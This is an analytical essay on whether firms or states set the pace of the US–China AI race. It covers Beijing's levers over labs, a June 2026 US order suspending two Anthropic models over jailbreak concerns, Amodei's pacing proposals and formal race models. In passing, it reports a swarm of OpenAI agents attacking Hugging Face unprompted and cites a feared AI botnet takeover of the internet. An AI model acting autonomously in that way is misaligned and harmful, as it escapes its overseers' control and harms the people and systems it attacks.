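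Government guidance on which chips to buy can change a lab's speed. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's, and that failed training runs had delayed the model. A month later, the newspaper reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Beijing also wanted customers for Chinese chipmakers, and in DeepSeek's case the resulting guidance slowed a leading lab.

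But the guidance doesn't seem to have been absolute. Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO* says that in October 2026 DeepSeek was moving more training to domestic chips while still relying on Nvidia's for the most complex work.

Registration lets the state keep a model off the Chinese market. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion. At the end of that month, Baidu, Z.ai and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public after getting approval. The rules cover only public services inside China, so a lab can train a model, test it and use it internally without permission. Registration therefore affects the date of a public launch more than the speed of research.

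Party organisations are common inside Chinese companies. The party's constitution requires one in any company with at least three party members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions the organisation needs to operate. In state-owned companies these bodies discuss major business decisions. In private companies their formal role is narrower and includes guiding the company to obey the law. A party secretary could still pass on an official's wishes, but a party branch at a lab is weak evidence of who chose the lab's last release date.

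The Chinese state can also take a small stake in a company that comes with special rights. In January 2023, a fund set up by the internet regulator bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Officials have mostly used such stakes to supervise what people see online, so they are useful for censoring a chatbot but less obviously for deciding how much computing power a lab spends on its next model.

China's National Intelligence Law, in force since 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. An officer could cite it to demand a lab's user data or a copy of an unreleased model. The lab would normally have to keep the demand secret, so outsiders can't infer much from a lack of public cases. But the law is about helping intelligence agencies, and giving them a copy of a model doesn't let them decide when the lab finishes it.

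Military procurement connects some Chinese labs to the army. CSET's survey found that many of the army's AI suppliers are private. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Z.ai, saying that the company was helping to modernise the Chinese military. Z.ai rejected the accusation. Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't show that Z.ai depends on military customers enough for the army to set its pace.

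### How Beijing reversed Meta's purchase of Manus

Beijing's best-documented intervention against an AI company concerned Manus, whose AI agent can browse the web and write reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025, it moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for $2 billion.

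Chinese regulators started reviewing Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in January 2026. In March, the authorities stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. According to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, the state planning agency ordered the companies in April to cancel the purchase, although it had already closed and Meta had put some of Manus's technology into its own products.

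Meta complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Meta was about to unwind the deal completely, and Manus was becoming independent again (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

The Manus case shows that Beijing can still act against a company that has moved to Singapore, at least while its founders still travel to China, and that officials will restrict individuals' travel to get what they want. But the dispute was about who could own the technology. The order didn't specify how quickly Manus should develop its agent, and Manus builds a product for users and isn't a frontier lab.

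Beijing seems to be making it harder for others to leave. It has pressed Chinese companies to give up their offshore holding companies before they go public. In November 2026, Moonshot was close to dissolving its Cayman Islands holding company and moving investors' shares into its main Chinese company, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*. The stated aims are better governance and transparency, but the change also puts more of the company under Chinese law.

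Regulators can disrupt a company's plans in less dramatic ways. By October, they had reportedly opened a data-security investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Straits Times noted that it was unclear how tighter oversight would affect Moonshot's plans to go public. A long delay in listing could slow research at a lab that needs the money to buy chips, even if no official mentioned research.

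### The difference between stopping a lab and running it

Most of the powers above let Beijing restrict a company's choices without making them for it. Beijing can refuse registration, block a sale, open an investigation or discourage a purchase, and the company then has to find another way forward. To set a lab's pace from day to day, the government would have to do more, such as having a ministry approve training schedules or tell a lab to release a model before it had finished testing.

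The power to stop a lab isn't always separate from control over its pace, since it can influence decisions that nobody formally reviews. If Liang expected a release to embarrass Beijing and prompt an investigation, he might delay it without being ordered to. Officials would then slow DeepSeek while appearing to leave it alone. This influence would make labs more cautious about what officials care about, which may include political speech and foreign ownership more than the risk of losing control of an AI system.

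Official guidance on which chips to use comes closest to setting the pace. A lab usually takes longer to train a model on unfamiliar hardware, and officials who push it to switch are accepting that delay. But even then, officials changed only the conditions under which DeepSeek worked, and the lab still had to decide when the model was good enough to release.

On the control test, this suggests treating Chinese labs as firms when forecasting ordinary releases, while allowing for sudden state intervention. The answer is different on the authority test, because the Manus order adds to the evidence from registration that Beijing could bind all its labs.

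### Private rivalry or national orchestration

Analysts disagree about what drives China's AI industry. RAND credited most of the industry's growth to innovation at private companies, with state support making them more competitive. Lin thinks market forces matter as much as state direction, and describes Beijing as struggling to impose order on thousands of companies with conflicting incentives. Chan describes several simultaneous races, in efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into machines, and says Beijing's priorities and the labs' shortage of chips and money both contribute to them.

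Other analysts give the state a larger role. The Jamestown Foundation describes frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy as two halves of one party-state plan, each supporting the other. The Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* argues that Americans misjudge the race by scoring it on benchmarks, data centres and progress towards general AI, while the Chinese measure success differently. Its title suggests that provinces compete with one another even as Beijing coordinates them.

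The two readings are easier to reconcile if one separates chips from models. Chan compares China's effort to make its own advanced chips to the Manhattan Project. Huawei coordinates a group of factories and equipment makers, the government supports firms that build chipmaking machines, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past American export controls. The chip effort looks nationally coordinated. In AI models, companies compete for customers and researchers, and it is harder to find anyone assigning them different tasks.

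Chinese AI companies sometimes give up something valuable because Beijing asks them to, as the Manus and Moonshot cases show, and this is a good test of state control. But if officials wanted to stop the price wars and poaching, they haven't managed to. This suggests that their control is stronger over a single, visible transaction than over thousands of everyday business decisions.

### Whether Beijing wants general AI or adoption

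Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve the rest of the economy. The AI Plus plan aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government. Robotics is a major priority of both the latest five-year plan and a $138 billion national investment fund. A year earlier, RAND had similarly found that discussion in Beijing was less abstract than in Washington and more concerned with industrial uses.

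The labs' goals are more ambitious. Liang has repeatedly told investors that DeepSeek is pursuing AGI. Semafor reported in June 2026 that he hoped to at least double the size of every department, and that Z.ai planned to use money from a domestic share listing to pursue AGI too. If Chan is right about the government, these labs chose this goal themselves, which is further evidence that they control their own research.

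The Jamestown Foundation disagrees, since it reads Chinese plans as including targets for AGI. Part of the disagreement may come from translation. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so an official who wants one model for many factory jobs might use the same words as a founder who wants to match the human mind. A target containing the term is therefore weaker evidence of a plan to build human-level AI than its English translation suggests.

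Spending is probably a better guide than vocabulary, although the evidence is mixed. In June 2026 the national AI fund invested only about $150 million in DeepSeek, the lab most openly committed to AGI. By October, state investors had supplied about $4.3 billion of its second round. That could mean Beijing had become more interested in frontier research, but China Life and the state telecom companies may simply have wanted shares in a company whose value was rising fast. Their money was also still small next to the $650 billion that Chan says the four largest American data-centre companies planned to spend in 2026.

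The 2026 evidence suggests that Beijing mainly wants AI adoption and domestic chips, though it also supports frontier research. This matters for the stakes test because it gives Beijing less reason than DeepSeek or Alibaba to care about being first by a few weeks. DeepSeek gains if companies choose its model over Alibaba's, and Liang's personal fortune of about $55 billion depends largely on that. A government that mainly wants better factories gains about as much whichever Chinese lab wins.

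Military uses are an exception, because China's security agencies want AI for both attack and defence. A change in leadership or a sudden advance in American military AI could make that goal more important.

### The American government's hold on its labs

American labs get most of their money from private investors and customers, and their executives normally choose when to release models. Founders often own less of their companies than Liang does of DeepSeek. Amodei's fortune was about $22 billion in November 2026, a small fraction of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation that May. An American chief executive may therefore face more pressure from shareholders, although special voting rights can give a person or group more control than their shares alone would.

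The government is also a customer, but its military contracts didn't give it control over how the labs let people use their models. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The department then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that can keep its products out of military work. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, says the company still relies heavily on federal contracts. Even so, Anthropic went on to release its most powerful models, so the contracts hadn't given the government control of its pace.

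The US government came much closer to control in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said the only way to comply at once was to switch both models off for everyone.

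The Commerce Department issued the order. Anthropic's statement mentioned only "the US government", but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrawing "the controls in the June 12 letter" and referring to an evaluation by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Under those rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in San Francisco can count as exporting it, so rules meant for foreign trade could shut down a model within the United States.

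Officials feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards) and use them for attacks. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to fix flaws in a particular piece of software. It said other public models could find the same flaws, and applying this standard to every lab would halt nearly all new releases. The dispute is hard to judge from outside because the letter gave no details of the security concern and Anthropic had a large commercial interest in keeping the models online.

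Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and assign research teams to government priorities. It would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is.

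According to Bove, Politico reported that officials also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei resisted. An American lab could therefore refuse a request but not a legal order. The promised testing before release may make that distinction less clear. If federal testers ask for another month, a company whose best model has just been switched off will probably think carefully before refusing.

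The American order was faster than the Manus case and more directly about a frontier model. That doesn't mean Washington has more control over its labs than Beijing has, because a Chinese regulator that can refuse to register a public service may seldom need to recall one, and a private warning to a Chinese lab might never become public. In the American case, private ownership and open disagreement with the government didn't protect a lab from a sudden order.

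US export controls on chips also affect the pace of Chinese labs. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, but also pushed Beijing to speed up its own chip industry. For now, the US Commerce Department may therefore be slowing Chinese labs more than any agency in Beijing is.

Washington's authority over its own labs is strong but less organised than Beijing's. The Commerce Department can already restrict particular models. But Chan says that rules on AI risks are still undeveloped and mostly left to the private sector, and the White House Accord is voluntary. An order against one company does little to slow its rivals, which can take its customers while its models are offline.

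| Test | Chinese labs | American labs |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Founders and managers probably choose release dates. Officials influence chip purchases, share listings and foreign sales. | Executives normally choose release dates. The Commerce Department forced one lab to withdraw two models in June 2026. |
| Stakes | Founders and investors gain from beating other labs. The state mainly wants adoption, domestic chips and military uses. | Executives, staff and mostly private investors gain from beating other labs. The state wants military uses and to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. |
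| Authority | Beijing can bind every lab and already requires registration of many public AI services. | Washington could bind every lab by law, but has relied on export controls, contracts and voluntary promises. |

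## Firms that compete inside states that compete

If executives set the pace of the labs and governments set the conditions they work under, a model of the race needs both. In a model of nested competition, governments move first and choose subsidies, chip allocations and safety duties. The labs see those choices and then decide how fast to go and how much to spend on safety. A government therefore has to predict how labs at home and abroad would respond to each possible policy, then pick the policy whose result it likes best.

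Suppose two American labs each want to test a new model for four months, but test for only one because they fear falling behind each other. A Chinese lab is six months behind them. If Washington requires four months of testing, neither American lab loses ground to the other. But both release three months later than they would have, so if the Chinese lab keeps to its schedule, the American lead in released models shrinks from six months to three. Neither a pure firm model of the two American labs nor a pure state model is enough to judge this rule, because the reason for it is the rivalry between the labs and its drawback is a smaller lead over China.

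### How a small subsidy can decide which firm stays

Economists built models of this kind in the 1980s and called the field strategic trade theory. In James Brander and Barbara Spencer's *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1985), two governments set subsidies, and then two firms, one from each country, choose how much to sell in a third country. With so few firms in the industry, each can earn unusually high profits, and a subsidy can move some of those profits to the home firm. The subsidy makes it worthwhile for the home firm to sell more, and the foreign firm sells less because it expects this.

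Paul Krugman gave a simpler version with invented numbers in *Is Free Trade Passé?* (1987). Boeing and Airbus can each build a new airliner, but the market is big enough for only one. The table shows Boeing's profit first and Airbus's second.

| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing builds | −5, −5 | 100, 0 |
| Boeing stays out | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |

If Boeing has a head start and commits to building, Airbus stays out because it would lose 5 by building too. Suppose European governments promise Airbus 10 if it builds. Airbus then earns 5 if Boeing builds and 110 if Boeing doesn't, so it builds either way. Boeing would lose 5 by building, so it stays out. The subsidy of 10 has raised Airbus's profit from 0 to 110 and cost Boeing 100. Any subsidy above 5 would have led to the same choices.

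Washington can respond by promising Boeing 10 too. Both firms then build, and each earns 5 after its subsidy. Each government has paid 10, so each country is 5 worse off than if nobody had built the plane. Krugman also warned that a government rarely knows the payoffs well enough to choose the right subsidy. In reality, both companies kept building airliners, and the US and the European Union fought over the subsidies at the World Trade Organization for 17 years before a truce in 2021.

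AI resembles this example in some ways. Training a leading model costs a great deal before it earns anything, few firms can afford it, and government help can change whether a firm tries. Dropping a safety duty can also work like a subsidy, since removing a duty that would cost a lab 10 affects its decision in the same way as a payment of 10. The treasury pays nothing, but the risk of catastrophe rises, and part of that risk falls on the other country. A government that ignores this hazard externality could therefore find deregulation more attractive than a cash subsidy.

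But the AI market has room for more than one firm, and no leading lab is about to leave because a foreign government subsidised a rival. Each country also has several labs, and a subsidy to all of them partly pays for their rivalry with each other. Avinash Dixit showed in 1984 that the case for an export subsidy weakens as the number of home firms grows, because they already compete away each other's profits. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman found in 1986 that if firms compete on price instead of quantity, a government may do best to tax its own exporter. Chinese labs compete fiercely on price, so the theory doesn't clearly support subsidising them.

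In Brander and Spencer's model, the customers live in a third country, so each government can care only about profits. Many of an AI lab's customers live in its home country and would gain from a cheap foreign model. The airliner example also leaves out armies and catastrophes. The order of the moves still applies to AI, as does the idea that one government's policy can change what a foreign company does.

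### What happened in 43 simulated races

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of very advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) looks back on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. In the basic design, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. In each turn, which covers two years, the teams choose up to two policy actions and divide their research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

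The facilitators saw companies race on their own mainly when governments gave them a lot of freedom and ignored the risks. In most games, governments raced through companies by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. Governments raced each other directly in a large minority of games, and often had to nationalise companies to do so because the companies were better at research.

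Players usually split into national blocs. Those playing China and a Chinese company spent most of their turns planning together at one table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. The American government had to work harder for cooperation and often offered companies something in return, such as favourable rules. American companies still acted without their government's knowledge more often than Chinese companies did. Joint organisations tended to appear in the middle of a game and nationalisation towards the end. This suggests that the main competitors could change during a race, from firms at the start to states once the technology looks decisive.

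National blocs didn't make the players more careful. Company teams told governments that safety was important, then often neglected it until the end. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

All of this comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and helped write the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and their memories aren't independent because they had swapped experiences over the years. Some of the results also come from the design, because the designers built the game so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early. The game had only two company teams, so it couldn't show several labs competing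 inside each country.

Most games included people who worked on AI or were training to, and many players came from groups already worried about its risks. None of the listed locations was in China. The unity of the Chinese bloc may therefore reflect how these players imagined China. Real Chinese labs undercut each other's prices and hire away each other's staff, and founders probably choose the release dates. The games are better evidence about how rivalry could escalate than about how closely Beijing and its labs work together today.

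### Amodei's case for slowing within the lead

Dario Amodei made the best-known argument with a nested structure. In September 2026, he proposed that labs slow down together, but only as far as their lead over China allows. His argument has six premises.

1. AI is becoming dangerous faster than safety work can keep up. AI now helps to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei worries that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.
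2. Extra time would be useful. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Researchers can now study these behaviours directly, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.
3. Labs can slow down together if outsiders can check that they do. He wants evaluators to work inside each lab with access like an employee's.
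4. A Chinese lead in AI would be a serious danger to national security.
5. American labs therefore can't slow by more than their lead, or Chinese projects would pass them.
6. Democracies can widen that lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, lists his proposed measures, which include restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping smuggling, and preventing the theft of models. He expects them to work over three to five years.

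Amodei's first three premises concern competition between firms, and the next three concern competition between states. The fifth is the weakest because it shifts from firms to states partway through. The lead he relies on is between companies' models, but the danger he fears is to a country.

Amodei also proposed cooperation with China in stages. Kumari describes stages ranging from bans on certain dangerous uses, through testing for acute risks and a global standards body, to a possible limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei considers a broad limit on AI progress much harder, because a country could gain enormously by cheating. He wants any agreement to be either verifiable or narrow enough that cheating wouldn't bring an overwhelming military advantage.

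The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that the limit on self-improvement may fail this condition. Amodei compares the limit to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the labs might solve this problem in the United States, but China would have to let them in too.

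His second essay relies more on law. In September, he had urged companies to set standards voluntarily while legislation was under way, because "passing laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under such a law, the government would set a common speed limit for companies, as in the first stage of a nested model.

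He still rejects stopping or pausing, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping its export controls. He also thinks competition can improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The evidence that competition improves safety is his own account of Anthropic's recruiting, so it is hard to weigh against the commercial pressure to hurry, which he acknowledges.

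Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for the choice between slowing and stopping because, if careful work can't make advanced AI safe, a slowdown that lasts as long as the lead would only postpone the danger.

### How long a leader could stop

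A six-month lead might seem to allow a pause of six months, but Gan argues that it could allow 12. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to learn and has to rely on its own research. The time it needs to catch up is

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader.

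For example, suppose the leader and the follower both move one unit a month and the follower is six units behind. About 0.8 units of the follower's monthly progress come from learning and 0.2 from its own research, so δ is about 0.13. If the leader stops, the follower covers the first three units in just under four months. By then it has half as much left to learn, so the last three units take about eight months.

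But Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time as inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, then calculated that for both to be true, the follower would have to get 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If learning supplied only 41%, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months, and if it supplied nothing, in six. Amodei's room to slow down therefore depends on how much Chinese labs rely on American work.

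ChinaTalk gives some support to the view that Chinese labs rely heavily on American ones. It estimates that China's lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if Chinese labs couldn't follow American labs closely. Chinese labs can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American labs have already proved, and benefit from leaks and espionage. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American labs' computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer might not shrink the lead at all, since Chinese labs would also have to wait longer to learn from them. These are one analyst's estimates, but they make it less likely that China would keep its present pace if American labs slowed down.

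Slowing also risks the lead less than stopping does. In the example above, if the leader moves at half speed, the gap shrinks from six units towards 2.2 and then stays there. The follower never overtakes the leader, because half speed is still faster than the follower's own research. But a smaller gap leaves the leader less time to respond if something goes wrong.

Both kinds of measure that Amodei wants would delay the follower in Gan's model. Without them, the follower catches up in 12 months. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises that to 14.9 months, and slowing its own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Better security at American labs would do the first, and chip controls would do something like the second. This doesn't show that security is the better investment, because the two cuts differ in size and Gan doesn't include their costs.

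### Domestic rules that raise the global risk

A rule that makes American labs safer could still make the world less safe. Gan models several rules for the leader while the follower races at full speed. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country. In the middle column, all danger ends when the first country reaches the final level of AI, for example because it can then defend everyone. In the last column, the other country carries on and remains dangerous until it reaches that level too.

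| Leader's policy | Danger ends with first arrival | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spend 5% of compute on research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Cap the risk in each month | 97% | 99% |
| Do research only with older models | 87% | 97% |

The monthly cap and the older-model rule cut the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively. But they slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up with less safety knowledge. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 47 under the cap and 36 under the older-model rule. A limit on research computing power that lasts for the whole period spreads the delay more evenly and does much better.

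This matters for Amodei's proposed law, since a speed limit that applies only to the final stage of self-improvement might slow the leader at the worst time. But the result depends on what happens after the first arrival. If both countries finish, the cap makes almost no difference, the older-model rule reduces the risk slightly, and the pause, which looks best in the middle column, reduces it by only five percentage points.

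A foreign rival also changes how strict a domestic rule should be. In Gan's model of labs without a foreign rival, the best common rule let them use 0.06% of their compute for research. Under that rule, a foreign follower six months behind would overtake them after about 13.6 months. If one research share has to apply throughout and safety spending doesn't change, a share of about 2.5% minimises the global risk. That is about 40 times as much research as under the earlier rule, but a twentieth of what the racing labs do. It lowers the risk from 80% to 57% if danger ends with the first arrival. In this model, a domestic rule is still worth having despite competition with China, but it should be looser.

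Gan treats each country as a single programme and fixes the follower's policy in advance. The follower slows when it has less to learn, but it can't choose to be more careful because the leader has slowed, or to race harder because it sees an opening. Several competing Chinese labs could behave quite differently, so the percentages matter less than the warning to check when a rule would slow the leader.

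### How large a lead is enough

Zilan Qian objects in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. Amodei treats the American lead as room to slow down, while David Sacks thinks it is so short that every month counts. Neither says how many months of lead would change his mind, so officials can always say the lead is still too small. Bauschard (2026) adds in *The Race to What?* that Amodei doesn't explain which capabilities the lead should cover, or how a slightly better model would produce military domination.

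Officials could use Gan's model to set a number, starting from how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help a lot. In Gan's calibration, a complete halt of one year would use up a six-month lead, and a halt of two years would lose it even if the follower learned half as fast. A slowdown short of a halt could last longer. But officials would learn only how long they could slow down before China drew level. They would still have to decide how much of a lead to keep, which depends on how much harm they think China could do with equal or better AI.

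Washington's attempts to widen its lead could also make China less willing to cooperate. The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper was responding to an essay by the head of a company but wrote of Washington's hegemony, so it treated the American firm as part of the American state. It isn't a neutral source, and its editors may have wanted to discredit the proposal whatever it contained. Still, even Chinese officials who aren't hostile can see that Amodei wants their labs to have fewer chips.

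The New Indian Express makes a related objection using Roussel and colleagues' model of two states. It places Amodei's plan in the situation where the leader pauses and the laggard races for a chance to overtake. It argues that this situation ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that cutting the laggard's chip supply doesn't increase that fear. Sharing evidence about dangerous incidents might increase it. In September 2026, the White House took steps to establish an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is far from an agreement on speed, but it could give both governments a more similar view of the danger.

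### How companies use China to resist regulation

American technology companies have cited competition with China to oppose many kinds of regulation. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018, an Associated Press photographer captured his notes. If senators asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to reply that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies. The proposal to break up Facebook concerned market power, not the speed of AI research.

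OpenAI used a similar argument in its March 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy. It asked the federal government to override state AI laws and warned that China could benefit from the patchwork of rules. It also wanted to keep training on copyrighted works. It wrote that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unlimited access to data and American companies didn't. Two months later, its chief executive Sam Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. In 2023, he had suggested to the Senate that a new agency license the most powerful models.

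Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, and complained that American states could produce 50 new sets of rules. He soon softened the prediction. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every American lab and wanted permission to sell more of them to China, so it stood to gain from faster American development and looser export controls.

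Companies also use China to argue for rules. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) told Congress that AI built in authoritarian countries would inevitably carry authoritarian values, and that America needed both to win and to deal with the risks. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025 made export controls "even more existentially important" (quoted in ChinaTalk). Those controls may well be good for national security, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

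The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), argues that such claims lead each country to weaken its safety rules for fear of the other, leaving both less safe. He also thinks any advantage would be short-lived, since the gap between American and Chinese models on one measure fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a gap in scores is a poor guide to how many months one country lags the other. It is also doubtful that the deregulation is mutual, since Beijing requires many public AI services to register. Chinese labs have stayed fairly close to the frontier despite such rules, but the rules mostly control content and public release, so this doesn't show that a limit on research would do little to slow AI progress.

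The companies have a reasonable case on some points. A law that binds only American labs can make them lose ground, as the testing example showed, and complying with 50 different state laws could use up staff time without making any model safer. Amodei takes the worry about losing ground seriously but thinks some laws are too light to have that effect. In October 2025, he disputed the claim that state regulation would hand China the lead, and defended SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He had also criticised a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Semafor reported that the Trump administration saw Anthropic as a drag on the American lead.

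A useful check on these arguments is therefore to estimate how many months a rule would delay a company. Publishing a safety protocol takes almost no time away from research. An extra month of testing uses up at most a sixth of a six-month lead, and less if Chinese labs also have to wait for the new model. A deep cut in research computing power could shorten the lead much more. A company that warns about China without estimating the delay hasn't shown that the rule would affect the race.

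A company's support for regulation deserves the same scrutiny. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. A limit that froze companies' current positions would protect the leader from those trying to catch up. According to The New Indian Express, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The newspaper answered with the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Stigler's argument explains export controls better than embedded evaluators, because Anthropic accepted evaluators before any law required its rivals to do the same.

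## What each choice predicts about speed and safety

Running the same model with firms as the players and then with states can show what the choice of competitor changes. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between "teams", which could be firms or states. They recommend building trust "between nations and groups", while *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to firms.

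### One race with either kind of player

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, where e is its enmity toward its rivals. When µ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners, so skipping a few tests rarely changes who wins.

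Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. The safety level then follows in five steps:

1. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n.
2. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ.
3. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e, because a safe victory is worth e more than a rival's safe victory and the AI is safe with probability s. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ.
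4. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous. This matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n.
5. No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n.

Solving for s gives

s = µ/(n × e)

up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams lowers safety because of the fourth step: a team that probably won't win has less reason to worry about what its AI would do if it did.

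The table uses µ = 0.9. The values for n and e are invented.

| Players | n | e | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hostile states | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Six firms | 6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Three firms | 3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Three firms that care only about profit | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Two states that fear disaster much more than defeat | 2 | 0.3 | 1 |

Moving from firms to states lowers the number of players and usually raises the enmity between them, and the danger depends only on the product of the two. Two hostile states are exactly as dangerous as six firms with a third as much enmity. We therefore can't tell which race is more dangerous just from knowing whether the competitors are firms or states.

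The formula also covers teams that dislike some rivals more than others, as long as every team is in the same position and e stands for its average enmity. Suppose three American and three Chinese labs each have an enmity of 0.3 toward the other two labs in their own country and 0.9 toward the three abroad. The average is 0.66, and safety falls to about 0.23, lower than with six friendlier firms or two hostile states. If each government made its three labs act as one, there would be two teams with an enmity of 0.9, and safety would rise to 0.5.

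Armstrong and colleagues also suggest encouraging teams to merge, though their model does not account for the great deal of power a merger would put in one organisation. The alternative is to lower enmity, for example through a windfall clause, in which a firm promises to share extraordinary profits from AI. A firm that lost the race to a signatory would then lose less.

### When the players know how far ahead they are

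Labs do know something about each other, since they publish models and test scores. Armstrong and colleagues defend the assumption of complete ignorance by pointing out that people can know their own budget and staff without knowing how hard advanced AI is to build. But they also give formulas for two other cases. Applied to the same players, these give the following chances of disaster:

| Players | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
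|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, e = 0.9 | 50% | 68% | 67% |
| Six firms, e = 0.3 | 50% | 69% | 60% |
| Three firms, e = 0.3 | 0% | 58% | 40% |

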